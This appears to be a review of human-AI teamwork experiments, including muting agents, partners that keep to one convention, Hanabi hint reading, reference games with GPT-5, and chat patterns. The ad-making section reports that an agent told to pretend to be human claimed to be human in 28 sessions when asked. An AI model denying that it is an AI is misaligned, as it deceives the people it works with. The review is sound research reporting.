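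In the trivia tournament that Gor and colleagues ran, every team but one gained from muting its AI teammates. The exception was a strong human team, which muted the agents too readily and lost points they would have won. Teams also muted agents more often on topics where the agents were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning, so people can choose sensibly when to intervene. The researchers judged each muting decision by estimating how many points the team would have scored with the agent left on. This estimate is uncertain when an agent gave a wrong answer early, because nobody knows whether a teammate would later have answered correctly.

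Simulators and games make such comparisons easier. Researchers could save the state of the game just before a person steps in, then run it several times with the agent still in control. In hand-and-brain chess, they could have Maia play the role that the person took from it and compare the resulting moves. For the spacecraft, they would need to know its speed and position before each press, and whether the press brought the craft closer to the centre of the ring or the pilot had to reverse the press moments later. Qin and colleagues have published their data, so some of this may already be possible.

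Guo and colleagues calculated how often people returned control to the web agent after intervening. Some users stepped in fairly early, fixed one thing and let the agent continue, while others waited until late in the task and then finished it themselves. Unlike a brief correction, a lasting takeover also gives up the agent's help with the parts it does well. It can still be the better choice if the agent is likely to repeat the mistake.

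Pre-emptive interventions need a different test, because the error the person feared might not have happened even without the intervention. A single replay in which the agent gets it right doesn't show that the intervention was unnecessary. If an agent would complete a payment correctly 19 times out of 20, stopping it to check may still be sensible when the twentieth payment would go to the wrong person and the money couldn't be recovered.

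## How do people fit their own role around an agent that keeps to its plan?

People usually give way to the agent by working out what it does and choosing a route, job or pace that fits. When two partners have to match and only one can change, the fixed partner's habits become the team's plan, even if a better plan exists. Adjusting doesn't always improve the team's results. In a kitchen game, people took over more and more of the deliveries from an agent that never learned, but the pairs' scores stayed about the same. In a silent card game, however, people made fewer mistakes as they got used to their partner's timing.

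### Why the less flexible partner sets the plan

Suppose a person and an agent choose at the same moment between plans A and B. If both choose A, the team earns 10 points. If both choose B, it earns 8, and if they choose differently, it earns nothing. Plan A is better for the team, but the agent has only practised B and always chooses it.

The person doesn't know this at first. If they think the agent will play B with probability *p*, playing B earns 8*p* points on average and playing A earns 10(1 − *p*). B is the better choice when 8*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 10/18 (about 55.6 per cent). As the agent keeps playing B, the person's estimate passes that point and the team settles on the worse plan. If A were worth 1,000 points, the person would have reason to hold out longer, but the team would still settle on B because A earns nothing with a partner who is certain to play B.

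The switch can look sudden even if the person's estimate changes slowly. A person might start out as confident that the agent will play A as if they had already seen it play A nine times and B once. They would have to see 11 more Bs before switching, and for those 11 rounds they would seem to have learned nothing. Over 20 rounds the team would score 72 points, compared with 160 if the person had followed at once. In *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, Van Zoelen similarly describes how people and machines adapt to each other through stable strategies and sudden changes instead of gradual drift.

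If the agent might be able to change, insisting on A for a round can make sense. In a 20-round game, this loses the 8 points that B would have earned. If the agent then switches for good, the other 19 rounds each earn 2 more points, or 38 in total, so the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of a switch is above 8/38, about 21 per cent. In a game of five rounds or fewer, insisting on A can't raise the total score.

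Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) explain in *ConventionPlay* that a common way of training agents to work with strangers doesn't teach them to test whether a partner can adapt. Developers first produce a set of agents that each keep to one convention, then train another agent to work with any of them. The fixed agents lead and the new one learns to follow, even into a poor plan, because it has never trained with a partner that could change. Sriraman and colleagues instead trained their agent with partners that could follow some conventions but not others, so it had to find out what each partner could do before giving way. It did better than agents trained by earlier methods, although its partners in these tests were other trained agents, not people.

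Two flexible partners can also fail to coordinate. If they start out mismatched and each copies what the other has just done, they swap plans every round and never score. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every possible adaptive partner in repeated games of this general kind. An agent that keeps to its plan may lead poorly, but the person at least has a fixed plan to learn.

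A person can also gain the lead when the machine adapts quickly. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) had 20 people use a mouse or touchscreen to make a bar on a display as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the person's input and on a hidden number that the machine controlled. The machine's goal partly conflicted with the person's, and its best reply was always to match the person's input. The researchers varied how fast it moved towards that reply.

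When the machine changed its number slowly or not at all, people treated that number as given and chose the best response they could. The two ended up near the Nash equilibrium, the point at which neither side can do better by changing alone. When the machine adapted quickly, people in effect chose both numbers, and the outcome shifted to the one game theory predicts when the person leads and the machine follows, which was better for the person. In a follow-up, *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024), showing people a map of the costs around their current position moved outcomes back towards the Nash equilibrium. The map may have encouraged them to look for the best nearby point instead of noticing how the machine would react.

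The slow machine did not get its own best outcome, so being slow to change gave it only limited power. It did much better in another experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, where it learned how people reacted and used this to steer them. The bar game also differs from teamwork, where both sides have the same goal and the person who gives way shares in whatever the plan earns.

### Taking over the deliveries

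McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, give a clear example of people changing their role around an agent that does not learn. They rebuilt Cramped Room, a small Overcooked kitchen, and trained an agent for it by self-play. The agent delivered about 7.5 dishes a round when paired with a copy of itself. Online participants, who could not send messages, then played 20 rounds with either this agent or the same human partner throughout. After exclusions, the results covered 23 people with the agent and 18 human pairs.

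Pairs of humans improved steadily. Pairs of one person and one agent showed no significant change in score and stayed well below the scores of two copies of the agent. But the person delivered a growing share of the dishes over the rounds. The agent's rules stayed the same, so any trend in how the two divided the work must have started with the person.

McDonald and Gonzalez think people kept learning, but the agent's skill hid it because the agent could do most of the task alone. If a person delivers a soup that the agent would have delivered a moment later, the person's share rises but the team's total stays the same. This explanation fits the results, but people may also have less to learn with a fixed partner. Two people can try arrangements that require both to change their habits, while a person with a fixed agent can only look for the best response to the agent's habits. In the two-option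 game, the best response earns 8 points and the best joint plan earns 10.

It is also unclear why people chose deliveries. They may have noticed that the agent was already filling the pot and taken the job it left open, or they may have preferred the step that scores. The bonus was 3 cents per dish delivered, so anyone who thought only their own deliveries counted had a reason to carry the soup themselves. Testing people with a second agent that prefers to deliver would help separate these explanations, because people who fit in around their partner should then move to the onions.

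Deliveries are also a narrow measure of contribution. Someone who leaves the onions to the agent and waits at the pot could deliver every soup while doing less than half the work.

The comparison with human pairs is weaker evidence than the trend within the agent group. McDonald and Gonzalez recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. The bonus also stopped growing at $1.50, or 50 dishes, so a pair that averaged five dishes a round would have no financial reason to improve after the halfway point. Human pairs had the same limit but would have reached it later if they began with lower scores.

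The researchers removed participants who were inactive at least 97.5 per cent of the time or were away from the page for 90 per cent of a round. This excluded six of the 29 people who played with the agent. Some were probably not paying attention, but the same rule would remove a person who had decided that the agent could manage alone. The rising share of deliveries therefore describes people who stayed active, and the results may understate how often people leave the work to an agent. McDonald and Gonzalez present the experiment as a demonstration of their software, not as a definitive study.

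People need to learn an unchanging agent's habits only once, but in an experiment by Flathmann and McNeese, people also adapted to AI teammates that changed. The two note that researchers have mostly tried to make AI teammates adapt to people, and they argue that designers should also use people's natural ability to adapt. Whether a designer should rely on that ability depends on how much adapting burdens people and how much the team gains.

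### Learning a partner's pace in a silent card game

People can change jobs in Overcooked, but in the card game The Mind they can only adjust when they act. Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, used a two-player version with cards numbered 1 to 100. Each player gets one card on the first level, two on the second and so on up to ten. Together, they have to play all their cards in ascending order, without taking turns or communicating. A player who holds a 60 has to wait long enough for the partner to play a 55, but not so long that the partner gives up waiting and plays a 70.

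Yang and colleagues recruited 150 people and gave each of them one of five computer partners, so 30 people played with each kind:

- The Linear partner waits in proportion to the gap between the last card played and its own lowest card, at half a second per number. If the last card was 40 and it holds a 55, it waits 7.5 seconds.
- The Bayesian partner treats the other player's silence as evidence. The longer the silence lasts, the less likely it is that the other player holds a low card, and the partner plays once it is at least 85 per cent sure that its own card is lower.
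- Calibrated versions of these two partners also change their tempo to suit the pace of play.
- The Random partner ignores its cards and has an even chance of playing each second.

The Linear partner without calibration keeps to its plan most strictly, because it never changes its tempo. Suppose the last card was 40, the partner holds a 55, and a person who plays at 0.3 seconds per number holds a 60. The person will play after six seconds, before the partner plays its 55, and the team will make an error. To avoid this, the person has to slow down. A calibrated partner would partly adjust to the person. After seeing one card played at 0.3 seconds per number, it would change its tempo from 0.5 to 0.44.

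People's success rate rose over the game with all five kinds of partner. Not every rise was statistically significant, but the one with the uncalibrated Linear partner was (p < 0.01). None of the AI models that played the same game improved with all five partners, although some matched or beat people's overall results.

Some of the improvement with the calibrated partners could have come from the partners' own adjustments. Yang and colleagues therefore attributed each error to whoever had played too early, and compared the first and last thirds of each player's cards.

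| Player | Calibrated partner | Errors in first third | Errors in last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Linear | 18.8% | 12.6% |
| People | Bayesian | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-6 | Linear | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6 | Bayesian | 10.0% | 7.2% |

Both drops in people's errors were statistically significant, while their partners' error rates changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. People made roughly one fewer error in every 18 cards, which is about a third of a player's cards. The cards probably didn't get easier to play, because the average gap between neighbouring cards shrinks from about 34 on the first level to about 5 on the last, leaving much less time to tell them apart.

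Yang and colleagues have good evidence that people improved, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's GPT-6 adapted less than people did. GPT-6 made fewer errors than people from the beginning, so it had less room to improve. With the Bayesian partner, it improved by 2.8 percentage points, not far below people's 3.9, and each AI model played only ten games with each partner.

Some of what people learned may not have been specific to their partner, since they also improved with the Random partner, whose pauses carried no information about its cards. They could have been getting used to the game, or have learned a simple lesson such as playing low cards at once when the partner never waits long. A better test would switch partners halfway through. If people had learned the first partner's tempo, their errors should rise again after the switch.

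People improved most clearly with a fixed Linear partner, but they generally got the best combination of speed and success with Bayesian partners. The Bayesian partners may have suited the way people already played, since a Bayesian strategy best described most people's own timing when they played with one. The experiment had no human pairs, so it doesn't show how well two people would have done by adapting to each other.

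### A strength or a shifted cost?

If people adapt so readily, designers could make use of this. *Adaptation in Human Autonomy Teamwork* describes an experiment that paired participants with different partners and compared how their play changed. The team members who adapted most raised their team's performance. The experimenters were still extending the approach to teams with AI agents, so the result may not hold for those teams. When one partner is an agent that can't change, the team might work only if the person adapts.

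But a good team score doesn't mean the arrangement is good for the person. Suppose plan B in the two-option game earns the team 8 points but requires extra effort from the person equivalent to 3 points. The team's score is still 8, because it doesn't include that effort. The extra effort could be mental, as with the influential AI teammates that Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues studied. Asking people which teammate they prefer can reveal this kind of burden. Mayer, Karny and colleagues (2025) had participants choose the agent they preferred from five that adapted to people in different ways and to different degrees.

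The total time spent adapting also grows with the number of users. If it takes ten minutes to learn an agent's odd habit, 1,000 users spend about 167 hours learning it, so a developer who could remove the habit in a week would save far more time than the fix would take. It makes more sense for people to adapt when the agent has few users, when they will work with it for a long time, or when its plan is so good that they would want to learn it anyway.

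Agents that do more of the adapting can already work well with people. *From Following to Leading* describes one that sorts teammates into types from recorded games, then tracks which type its current partner resembles during the game. In a study with 119 participants, it scored higher than existing agents, and people rated it better for trust and for how smoothly the team worked. This suggests that relying on people to adjust, instead of building a better agent, has drawbacks. Constant change by the agent has a drawback too, because a partner whose habits keep shifting is harder to learn.

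Improving the agent can do harm at first, because people have built habits around the old version. Suppose someone has no initial expectation about the agent in the two-option game and sees it play B ten times. Developers then correct the agent, without telling anyone, so that it always plays A. If the person predicts the agent's next choice only from how often they have seen each option, they will keep playing B for another eight rounds, and the team will lose 64 points. At 2 extra points a round, the better plan needs 32 more rounds to make up the loss. A real person might notice the change sooner, and a short message from the developers would avoid most of the loss.

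## How do people read the moves of a teammate that does not talk?

People treat a silent teammate's moves as messages, and they read them well when the teammate chooses each move to prompt a particular response. In Hanabi, people misplayed far fewer cards with agents that chose hints this way than with one that only passed on information. People also dislike partners they cannot read, but how much they like a partner is a poor predictor of how many points they will score with it.

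### What "red" can mean

Suppose the red stack in a game of Hanabi has only a 1 on it and no other red card is in view. The partner points to one card in the person's hand and says it is red. Taken literally, the hint leaves nine possible cards: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only a 2 fits on the stack, so playing the card would fail seven times in nine.

But if the pair follow the convention that a colour hint on a single card means "play it now", the card must be a 2, and the person can safely play it without being told its number. Another pair might use the same hint to mean "keep this card". Experienced players write such rules down. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) describes a set from an online Hanabi community. These rules cover how to mark a card as safe to play or worth keeping, and how to tell which card a hint refers to.

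Now suppose the partner doesn't know the convention and names the colour only because the person lacked that information. The card is a red 4. The person plays it, the team loses a life, and one of the two red 4s is gone.

The agent can also misread the person. Suppose the person points to a red 2 in the agent's hand and expects the agent to play it. An agent that reads hints literally calculates a 22 per cent chance of success and holds on to the card. An agent with a different convention may do something worse. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) mentions learned agents that use a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card". If the red 2 is the fifth card, such an agent discards the card it was supposed to play. If the other red 2 is discarded too, the red stack can never get past 1, and the team loses four of its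 25 possible points.

A person with a new partner has to guess whether it follows the convention. If they think there is a 50 per cent chance that it does, the play succeeds with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/9, or about 61 per cent. One success raises their confidence in the partner from 50 to 82 per cent. One failure reduces it to zero, assuming that partners who follow the convention never make mistakes. Real players are more forgiving, but a bad hint is still much stronger evidence than a good one.

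### The convention gap

Because the odds in Hanabi can be calculated exactly, researchers can estimate how much better people do than the literal hints would allow. *The Convention Gap* compares two numbers for a set of *n* plays. For each play, the researchers count the arrangements of unseen cards that fit all the hints so far, and work out the probability *p* that the card would fail. If *f* of the plays actually failed, then:

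convention gap = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n* − *f*/*n*

If people played the red card in nine such situations, the literal odds would predict seven failures. If only two plays failed, the gap between the predicted and actual failure rates would be 7/9 − 2/9, or about 56 percentage points.

The researchers applied the formula to recorded games that people played with each other and with three rule-based agents, and to simulated games between other rule-based agents. The gaps in the table are calculated from unrounded figures.

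| Who played the card | Partner | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| Person | Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Person | Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Person | Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| Agent | Agent | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

People had a gap of 16.4 points across the three AI partners. The agents that played with each other had almost no gap, largely because they rarely took risks. In 82 per cent of their plays, the literal information already guaranteed success.

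Of the three AI partners, Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular action from the person. Full does this too, and also treats the person's hints as instructions. Outer mostly picks hints that tell the person something new. People took similar risks with all three, judged by the literal odds, but when they played a card straight after a hint, the play failed about 8 per cent of the time with Full or Intentional and 31 per cent with Outer.

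Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the person's hand than the other agents' hints did. But they were less useful because people seem to have taken them as advice to play, and only 44 per cent of the cards Outer pointed to were playable, compared with 57 per cent for Full and 59 per cent for Intentional.

This comparison is fairly strong because the original experiment assigned an agent at random for each game. Two of the 228 participants made more than half of the human plays, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. All 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full.

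The comparison between human and AI partners is weaker because the games between people came from a website whose community teaches conventions, so those players were probably better at reading hints from the start. The two groups differed most on cards that no hint had pointed to. These cards failed 22 per cent of the time in human pairs (69 per cent predicted) and 84 per cent of the time with AI partners (72 per cent predicted). Some people may have seen a signal that the agent had not sent. They may also have missed a real one, since a card is less likely to be playable if a partner that tends to point out playable cards has passed over it.

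A positive gap does not prove that two players share a convention. A player who hints only at playable cards will produce one even if their partner just plays whatever the last hint touched. The gap doesn't measure skill either. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compared the human pairs with five levels of a learned agent called Off-Belief. The first level learns to take earlier moves at face value, and each later level learns to read more into them. The fifth level averaged 24.2 points a game, compared with 18.5 for the human pairs, but its gap was smaller, at 21.7 points compared with 26.2 for the humans.

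Most of that difference came from a few rare situations in which a hint about one card prompted the player to play another. For instance, a pair might agree that pointing to a red 3 too early means that the newest card is the red 2. These plays made up about 4 per cent of all human plays. When the hint named a colour, people's gap was 61 points and the fifth-level agent's was 14. So a person who gives one of these agents such a hint will probably get no response, even though the agent is an excellent player and reads many other signals much as people do.

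### Good scores with a disliked partner

Siu and colleagues' 2021 experiment is the best-known evidence that people can dislike an agent without scoring worse with it. Each of the 29 participants played three games with SmartBot, a rule-based agent that uses common human conventions, and three with Other-Play, a learned agent. Participants didn't know which agent they were playing with, and the order varied. Other-Play's training is meant to keep it from developing private conventions, but it assumes that partners have trained in a similar way. The Other-Play games therefore tested whether an agent built to work with unfamiliar partners would suit people it had never played with.

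The scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but the ratings did. When participants compared the agents directly, they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better, felt better understood by it, and considered it more reliable and the better player. They were split only on mental workload, and their comments suggest that Other-Play was sometimes less work because they had given up on it. One participant said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

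The three people who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play all gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

The dislike came mainly from people who considered themselves experienced. The 19 self-described experts rated Other-Play much lower than the ten novices did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding, mostly by more than one standard deviation. The two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experts may expect a hint to mean something in particular, while novices have fewer expectations for a partner to violate. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner makes difficult.

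They also report that experience was associated with higher scores only with SmartBot, which would suggest that experts could not use their skill with Other-Play. But the correlations, 0.25 with SmartBot and 0.19 with Other-Play, are too close to show a real difference, even though only the first was statistically significant.

The experiment had 29 people play six games each, with a different deal every time. The scores were similar, but a sample this small could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The results show that people can strongly dislike an agent without losing many points, but not that the agents were equally good partners.

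### Learned agents that people liked

A larger experiment by the same group shows that the 2021 result does not reflect a general dislike of learned agents. Siu, Peña and colleagues (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, 2025) had 241 people play four games, the first for practice, with each of two agents drawn from a pool of eight. Participants then rated each agent on teamwork, trust, predictability and similar qualities, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score out of 35.

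The three levels of the Off-Belief agent in the pool received some of the highest ratings, above the rule-based agents. One likely reason is that they start by reading hints literally. A person can predict a partner that takes "red" to mean red, even without knowing how it was trained.

Other-Play and another learned agent, Any-Play, got low ratings. Yet when paired with unfamiliar AI partners, the two averaged about 16 points, more than any other agent in the pool, while the Off-Belief agents averaged between 12.5 and 15. With people, the Off-Belief agents scored higher. This reversal is a problem for developers who test agents by pairing them with unfamiliar AI partners.

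People rated SmartBot and Other-Play about the same this time, although participants in 2021 had clearly preferred SmartBot. This may be because most of the 241 participants had little experience of Hanabi, and in the earlier experiment it was the novices who rated the two agents alike.

To find out which moves annoyed people, the researchers gave them a button to click when their partner did something questionable. Of the clicks that followed a play, 43 per cent came after the agent played a card it could have known would fail. Of the clicks that followed a discard, 13 per cent came after it threw away a card it could have known was playable. In games between agents, every agent except one that moved at random made such blunders on roughly 1 per cent of turns or less.

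Siu and colleagues calculate that discarding known playable cards on one more turn in a hundred is associated with a nine-point drop in the rating. That figure goes further than the data support, because the non-random agents all made this mistake on between 0 and 0.5 per cent of turns and differed in many other ways. The clicks are better evidence because they record people's reactions to particular moves. More than half of the plays people questioned were not plain blunders, so some may have been reasonable moves that people did not understand.

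Attig and colleagues added a human partner to the comparison when they tested their questionnaires. Each of the 94 students played two games with another student, two with a rule-based agent called Piers and two with a learned agent called Rainbow. The students found out whether a partner was human only after playing with it, just before filling in the questionnaires. Ratings ran from 1 to 6.

| Average rating | Human | Piers | Rainbow |
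|---|---|---|---|
| How cooperative the partner seemed | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Sense of being a team | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Own contribution and support | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Participants rated Piers close to the human partner, and the difference was not statistically significant for the sense of being a team. They rated Rainbow more than a standard deviation below Piers on both main scales. General prejudice against AI can't explain this gap, because participants knew Piers was also an AI when they rated it. Piers and the human both scored 3.7 on predictability, while Rainbow scored 2.3.

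Rainbow had learned the game by playing with Piers. *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) found that most agents trained this way play well only with the partners they trained with. Students may therefore have disliked Rainbow because it played badly with them, because they could not follow it, or both. The questionnaire report gives no game scores that would separate these explanations. The students' ratings of their own contribution barely changed from partner to partner, so they do not seem to have blamed themselves when a game went poorly.

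### Short names that only one side uses

A language model can say anything, whereas a Hanabi agent has a fixed set of signals, so a person and a language model should find it easier to settle on shared meanings. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested this with 109 students and OpenAI's GPT-5. In each of 50 rounds, one partner described an abstract figure made of geometric shapes and the other tried to pick it out of a grid. The partners swapped roles each round and saw whether the choice was right. Each of the ten figures came up once in every block of ten rounds, so pairs could reuse a description that had worked.

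| Pair | Correct, first block | Correct, last block | Words per description, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |

Two people soon agreed on a short comparison, such as "the ice skater". Two copies of GPT-5 also settled on stable descriptions, but these were long accounts of triangles and angles that hardly got shorter. The copies made many errors at first, so they must have developed these descriptions during the game instead of understanding each other from the start.

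Pairs of a person and GPT-5 improved only slowly. People often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not take up. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, whether the person had understood the earlier description had no detectable effect on how much of its wording GPT-5 reused. In every other combination of describer and listener, the describer reused more of the earlier wording if it had worked last time.

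People kept more of the wording that had worked with GPT-5. But they did not shorten their messages as much as they would for another person, which left less pressure to settle on a brief shared name. Jones and colleagues report less about whether people learned to use the model's geometric style, so the evidence of a failure to adapt is stronger for the AI than for the people.

In a second experiment with 142 new participants, Jones and colleagues instructed some of the GPT-5 partners to use comparisons, keep descriptions short and shorten them further over time. Messages in these pairs became as short as those between people, and the model reused more of the wording that had succeeded. Accuracy rose slightly but stayed well below that of human pairs, which means that long descriptions and changing wording were only part of the problem. The researchers suggest that partners also need to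 see similar things in the figures from the start. For example, the name "leaping dancer" works only if both partners can see a dancer.

Other experiments also found that mixed pairs struggle, but they did not find that AI pairs succeed. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, used a similar task with pictures of objects that have no obvious names, and kept each partner in the same role throughout. Their AI pairs became less accurate over the rounds. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) cites earlier work in which five models failed to shorten their descriptions or adapt to their partner. Jones and colleagues ran GPT-5 with little reasoning time in October 2025. The strongest current models are well ahead of it and may pick up the names a person uses more readily.

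### Does dislike predict a worse result?

At least in Hanabi, people's ratings of an agent are only weakly related to their team's score. In the 2025 experiment, the correlation between the two was 0.35. Without the agent that moved at random, it fell to 0.20, so scores accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. A person whose team scored ten points more would on average rate the agent only two points higher on the 35-point scale. Luck with the cards adds noise to the scores, so the true link is probably somewhat stronger, but a player's dislike of the agent would still be a poor guide to the team's score.

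The link between ratings and scores is clearer when researchers compare agents instead of individual players. People rated Other-Play and Any-Play lower than the Off-Belief agents and also scored lower with them. In the task with abstract figures, people rated GPT-5 below human partners and were less accurate with it. The instructions that made GPT-5 more accurate also raised its ratings. An agent that many people dislike therefore deserves a closer look, even though one person's dislike is weak evidence.

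An agent that is hard to read can directly lower the team's score, whether or not people dislike it. Under Hanabi's normal scoring, people averaged 2.9 points with Outer and 12.1 with Intentional. Those records don't include ratings, so they can't show whether people disliked Outer, but they do show how much misunderstood hints can lower the score. Other-Play's best partners got high scores even though they found it frustrating, perhaps because an agent can waste a person's hints and still make up for it by playing well.

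Dislike of an agent might also do more harm over a longer period. Participants in these experiments played only a few games with each agent and could not replace it. The player who saw "no point" in giving more hints was already withdrawing, and outside a laboratory could have switched the agent off, much as the trivia teams muted theirs. To measure this harm, researchers would need to let people play for weeks and choose their partner before each game, then count the points people lose by avoiding an agent they would have done well with.

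## Do people talk more or less when an AI is on the team?

In a large experiment on advertising, people sent more messages when their only partner was an AI. They probably sent fewer when an AI joined two people in a group discussion. Messages to the AI should be counted separately from talk between people, because someone can send an AI many instructions while hardly speaking to a colleague. The evidence that an AI reduces talk between people is weaker, because the main experiments compared groups of two people and an AI with groups of three people.

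### Giving instructions to an AI partner

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make ads with either another person or an AI agent. Each pair had 40 minutes to make ads for a think tank's annual report. They worked on Pairit, a platform the researchers built that puts a chat window beside a shared page of text and images. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in October 2024 and could do everything its partner could except submit an ad. The researchers did not tell participants until afterwards whether their partner was human.

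People who worked with the agent sent about 35 messages each, 56 per cent more than the roughly 22 sent by people with a human partner. They also made 73 per cent fewer edits to the text themselves. They could ask the agent for a new headline instead of rewriting one.

Going by the published totals, the agent sent about 93 messages a session, more than two and a half times as many as its human partner. People wrote more to the agent than they would have to another person, but their share of the conversation fell from half to roughly a quarter.

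Much of this may be due to the agent's instructions, which required it, in capital letters, to consult its partner before taking any action. It also had to fill silences with questions or suggestions and put the partner's engagement ahead of getting things done. A person who has to approve every edit will write more messages than one whose partner just makes the edit. The difference appeared from the start, so people did not first have to learn how the agent worked. In the first tenth of the session, teams with the agent exchanged 3.9 messages a minute, while human pairs exchanged 1.6.

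Ju and Aral used a smaller language model to sort the messages by purpose. Roughly 47 per cent of messages from people working with the agent were about the task, compared with 38 per cent from people working with another person. Social and emotional messages made up roughly 46 per cent, compared with 57 per cent. But people with the agent wrote more overall, so they probably sent at least as many social and emotional messages as people with a human teammate, about 16 compared with 13. The model labelled each message without the rest of the chat, so it had no context to show whether "sounds good" was friendliness or permission to change a headline.

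Praise seems to have led the agent to do more of the writing. Its share was 6.6 percentage points higher in the three minutes after a person first praised its work than in the three minutes before. Human pairs showed no such rise. Ju and Aral think people discovered what the agent could do and then handed over more of the work. The agent may also have taken the praise as the approval it had been told to wait for.

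In human pairs, people who sent a larger share of social messages submitted more ads. The published estimates imply that someone whose messages were all social or emotional would submit about four more ads than someone who sent none of that kind. For people working with the agent, the estimates imply about half an ad fewer. Task-oriented messages to the agent were associated with higher-rated ads, but this does not show that a businesslike tone improves ads. People who know what a good ad needs may have more to say about it.

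### Did people talk differently because they knew it was an AI?

Of the people who worked with the agent and answered the final survey, 94.5 per cent recognised it as an AI, while only 57.4 per cent of those with a human partner correctly identified a human. Ju and Aral asked people to rate their belief on a seven-point scale and counted the midpoint as believing the partner was an AI. People who chose the midpoint because they were unsure were therefore counted as right if their partner was the agent and wrong if it was a person.

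In a statistical model that also included the human pairs, people who recognised the agent sent more messages and devoted more of them to the task. However, only 56 of the 1,010 people who worked with the agent and answered the question failed to recognise it. When Ju and Aral compared the two groups directly, the share of task-oriented messages was 53.6 per cent in the sessions of those 56 people and 56.2 per cent in the others' sessions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

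Recognition could also result from the conversation, because a person who writes more gets more replies and so more clues. In 97 of the 1,258 sessions with the agent, the person asked who or what the partner was or named an AI system. The agent was instructed to pretend to be human, but it admitted to being an AI in 37 of these sessions, claimed to be human in 28 and dodged the question in 32. Of the people who received a denial, 96 per cent still thought the agent was an AI.

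Ju and Aral randomised who got an AI partner but not who knew their partner was an AI, so they can't tell how much of the change came from people knowing this. They propose telling some people what their partner is and leaving others to guess.

### A pilot that volunteered too little

Older experiments studied the opposite problem, an AI teammate that communicated poorly because it had limited language ability. Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese, Nancy Cooke and their colleagues had teams of three fly a simulated remotely piloted aircraft to photograph targets. A navigator planned the route, a pilot flew the aircraft and a photographer took the pictures, all coordinating by text chat. In some teams the pilot was a computer program, called a "synthetic teammate", and the people had to write to it in plain, unambiguous sentences.

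Team members push information when they send it before anyone asks, and pull it when they ask for it. A photographer who tells the pilot that a picture is finished is pushing, and a pilot who has to ask is pulling. Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2017), in *Team situation awareness within the context of human-autonomy teaming*, found that teams with the synthetic pilot did less of both than all-human teams. Teams that pushed more information tended to perform better.

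The synthetic pilot was bad at anticipating what its teammates would need to know. The researchers thought that the people picked up the same habit, which made the whole team less forthcoming. This is plausible, but people may also have written less because composing messages for the program was tedious. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to see whether the navigator and photographer also volunteered less to each other, and whether they kept doing so after a human pilot took over. Today's language models don't have trouble with ordinary sentences, and in more recent experiments the problem has been AI teammates that write too much.

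### An AI that leads by talk

*Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 teams of two students and a GPT-4 agent with 37 teams of three students. Each team had 20 minutes to discuss a survival problem by text chat. They imagined an emergency landing, on the moon or in a cold wilderness, and ranked 15 salvaged items by importance.

The table gives averages for each member. The last four rows show the share of words in each category, as counted by a program with a fixed dictionary.

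| | AI teammate | People with the AI | People in all-human teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 23.0 | 17.2 | 21.5 |
| Words per message | 30.6 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| "We", "us", "our" | 5.2% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| "I", "me", "my" | 1.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Polite words | 0.3% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Social words | 10.7% | 12.6% | 9.6% |

The original table appears to have swapped the figures for words per message between the AI and its human teammates. This report uses the numbers from the written results, in which the AI's messages were much longer.

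People on teams with an AI sent 20 per cent fewer messages than people on all-human teams, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of the words written per team. The AI wrote about 700 and its two teammates about 270 between them, while three students without an AI wrote about 600. By this estimate, teams with an AI wrote more in total, even though the people on them wrote less.

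The AI led discussions by proposing ways to sort the items, setting priorities and repeatedly asking for agreement. People often gave short replies that accepted its plan. The AI also repeated itself, despite instructions to write short, natural messages. When one team finished its list and a student wrote "fire" to say they had done well, the AI took the word literally and replied that fire cannot burn on the moon.

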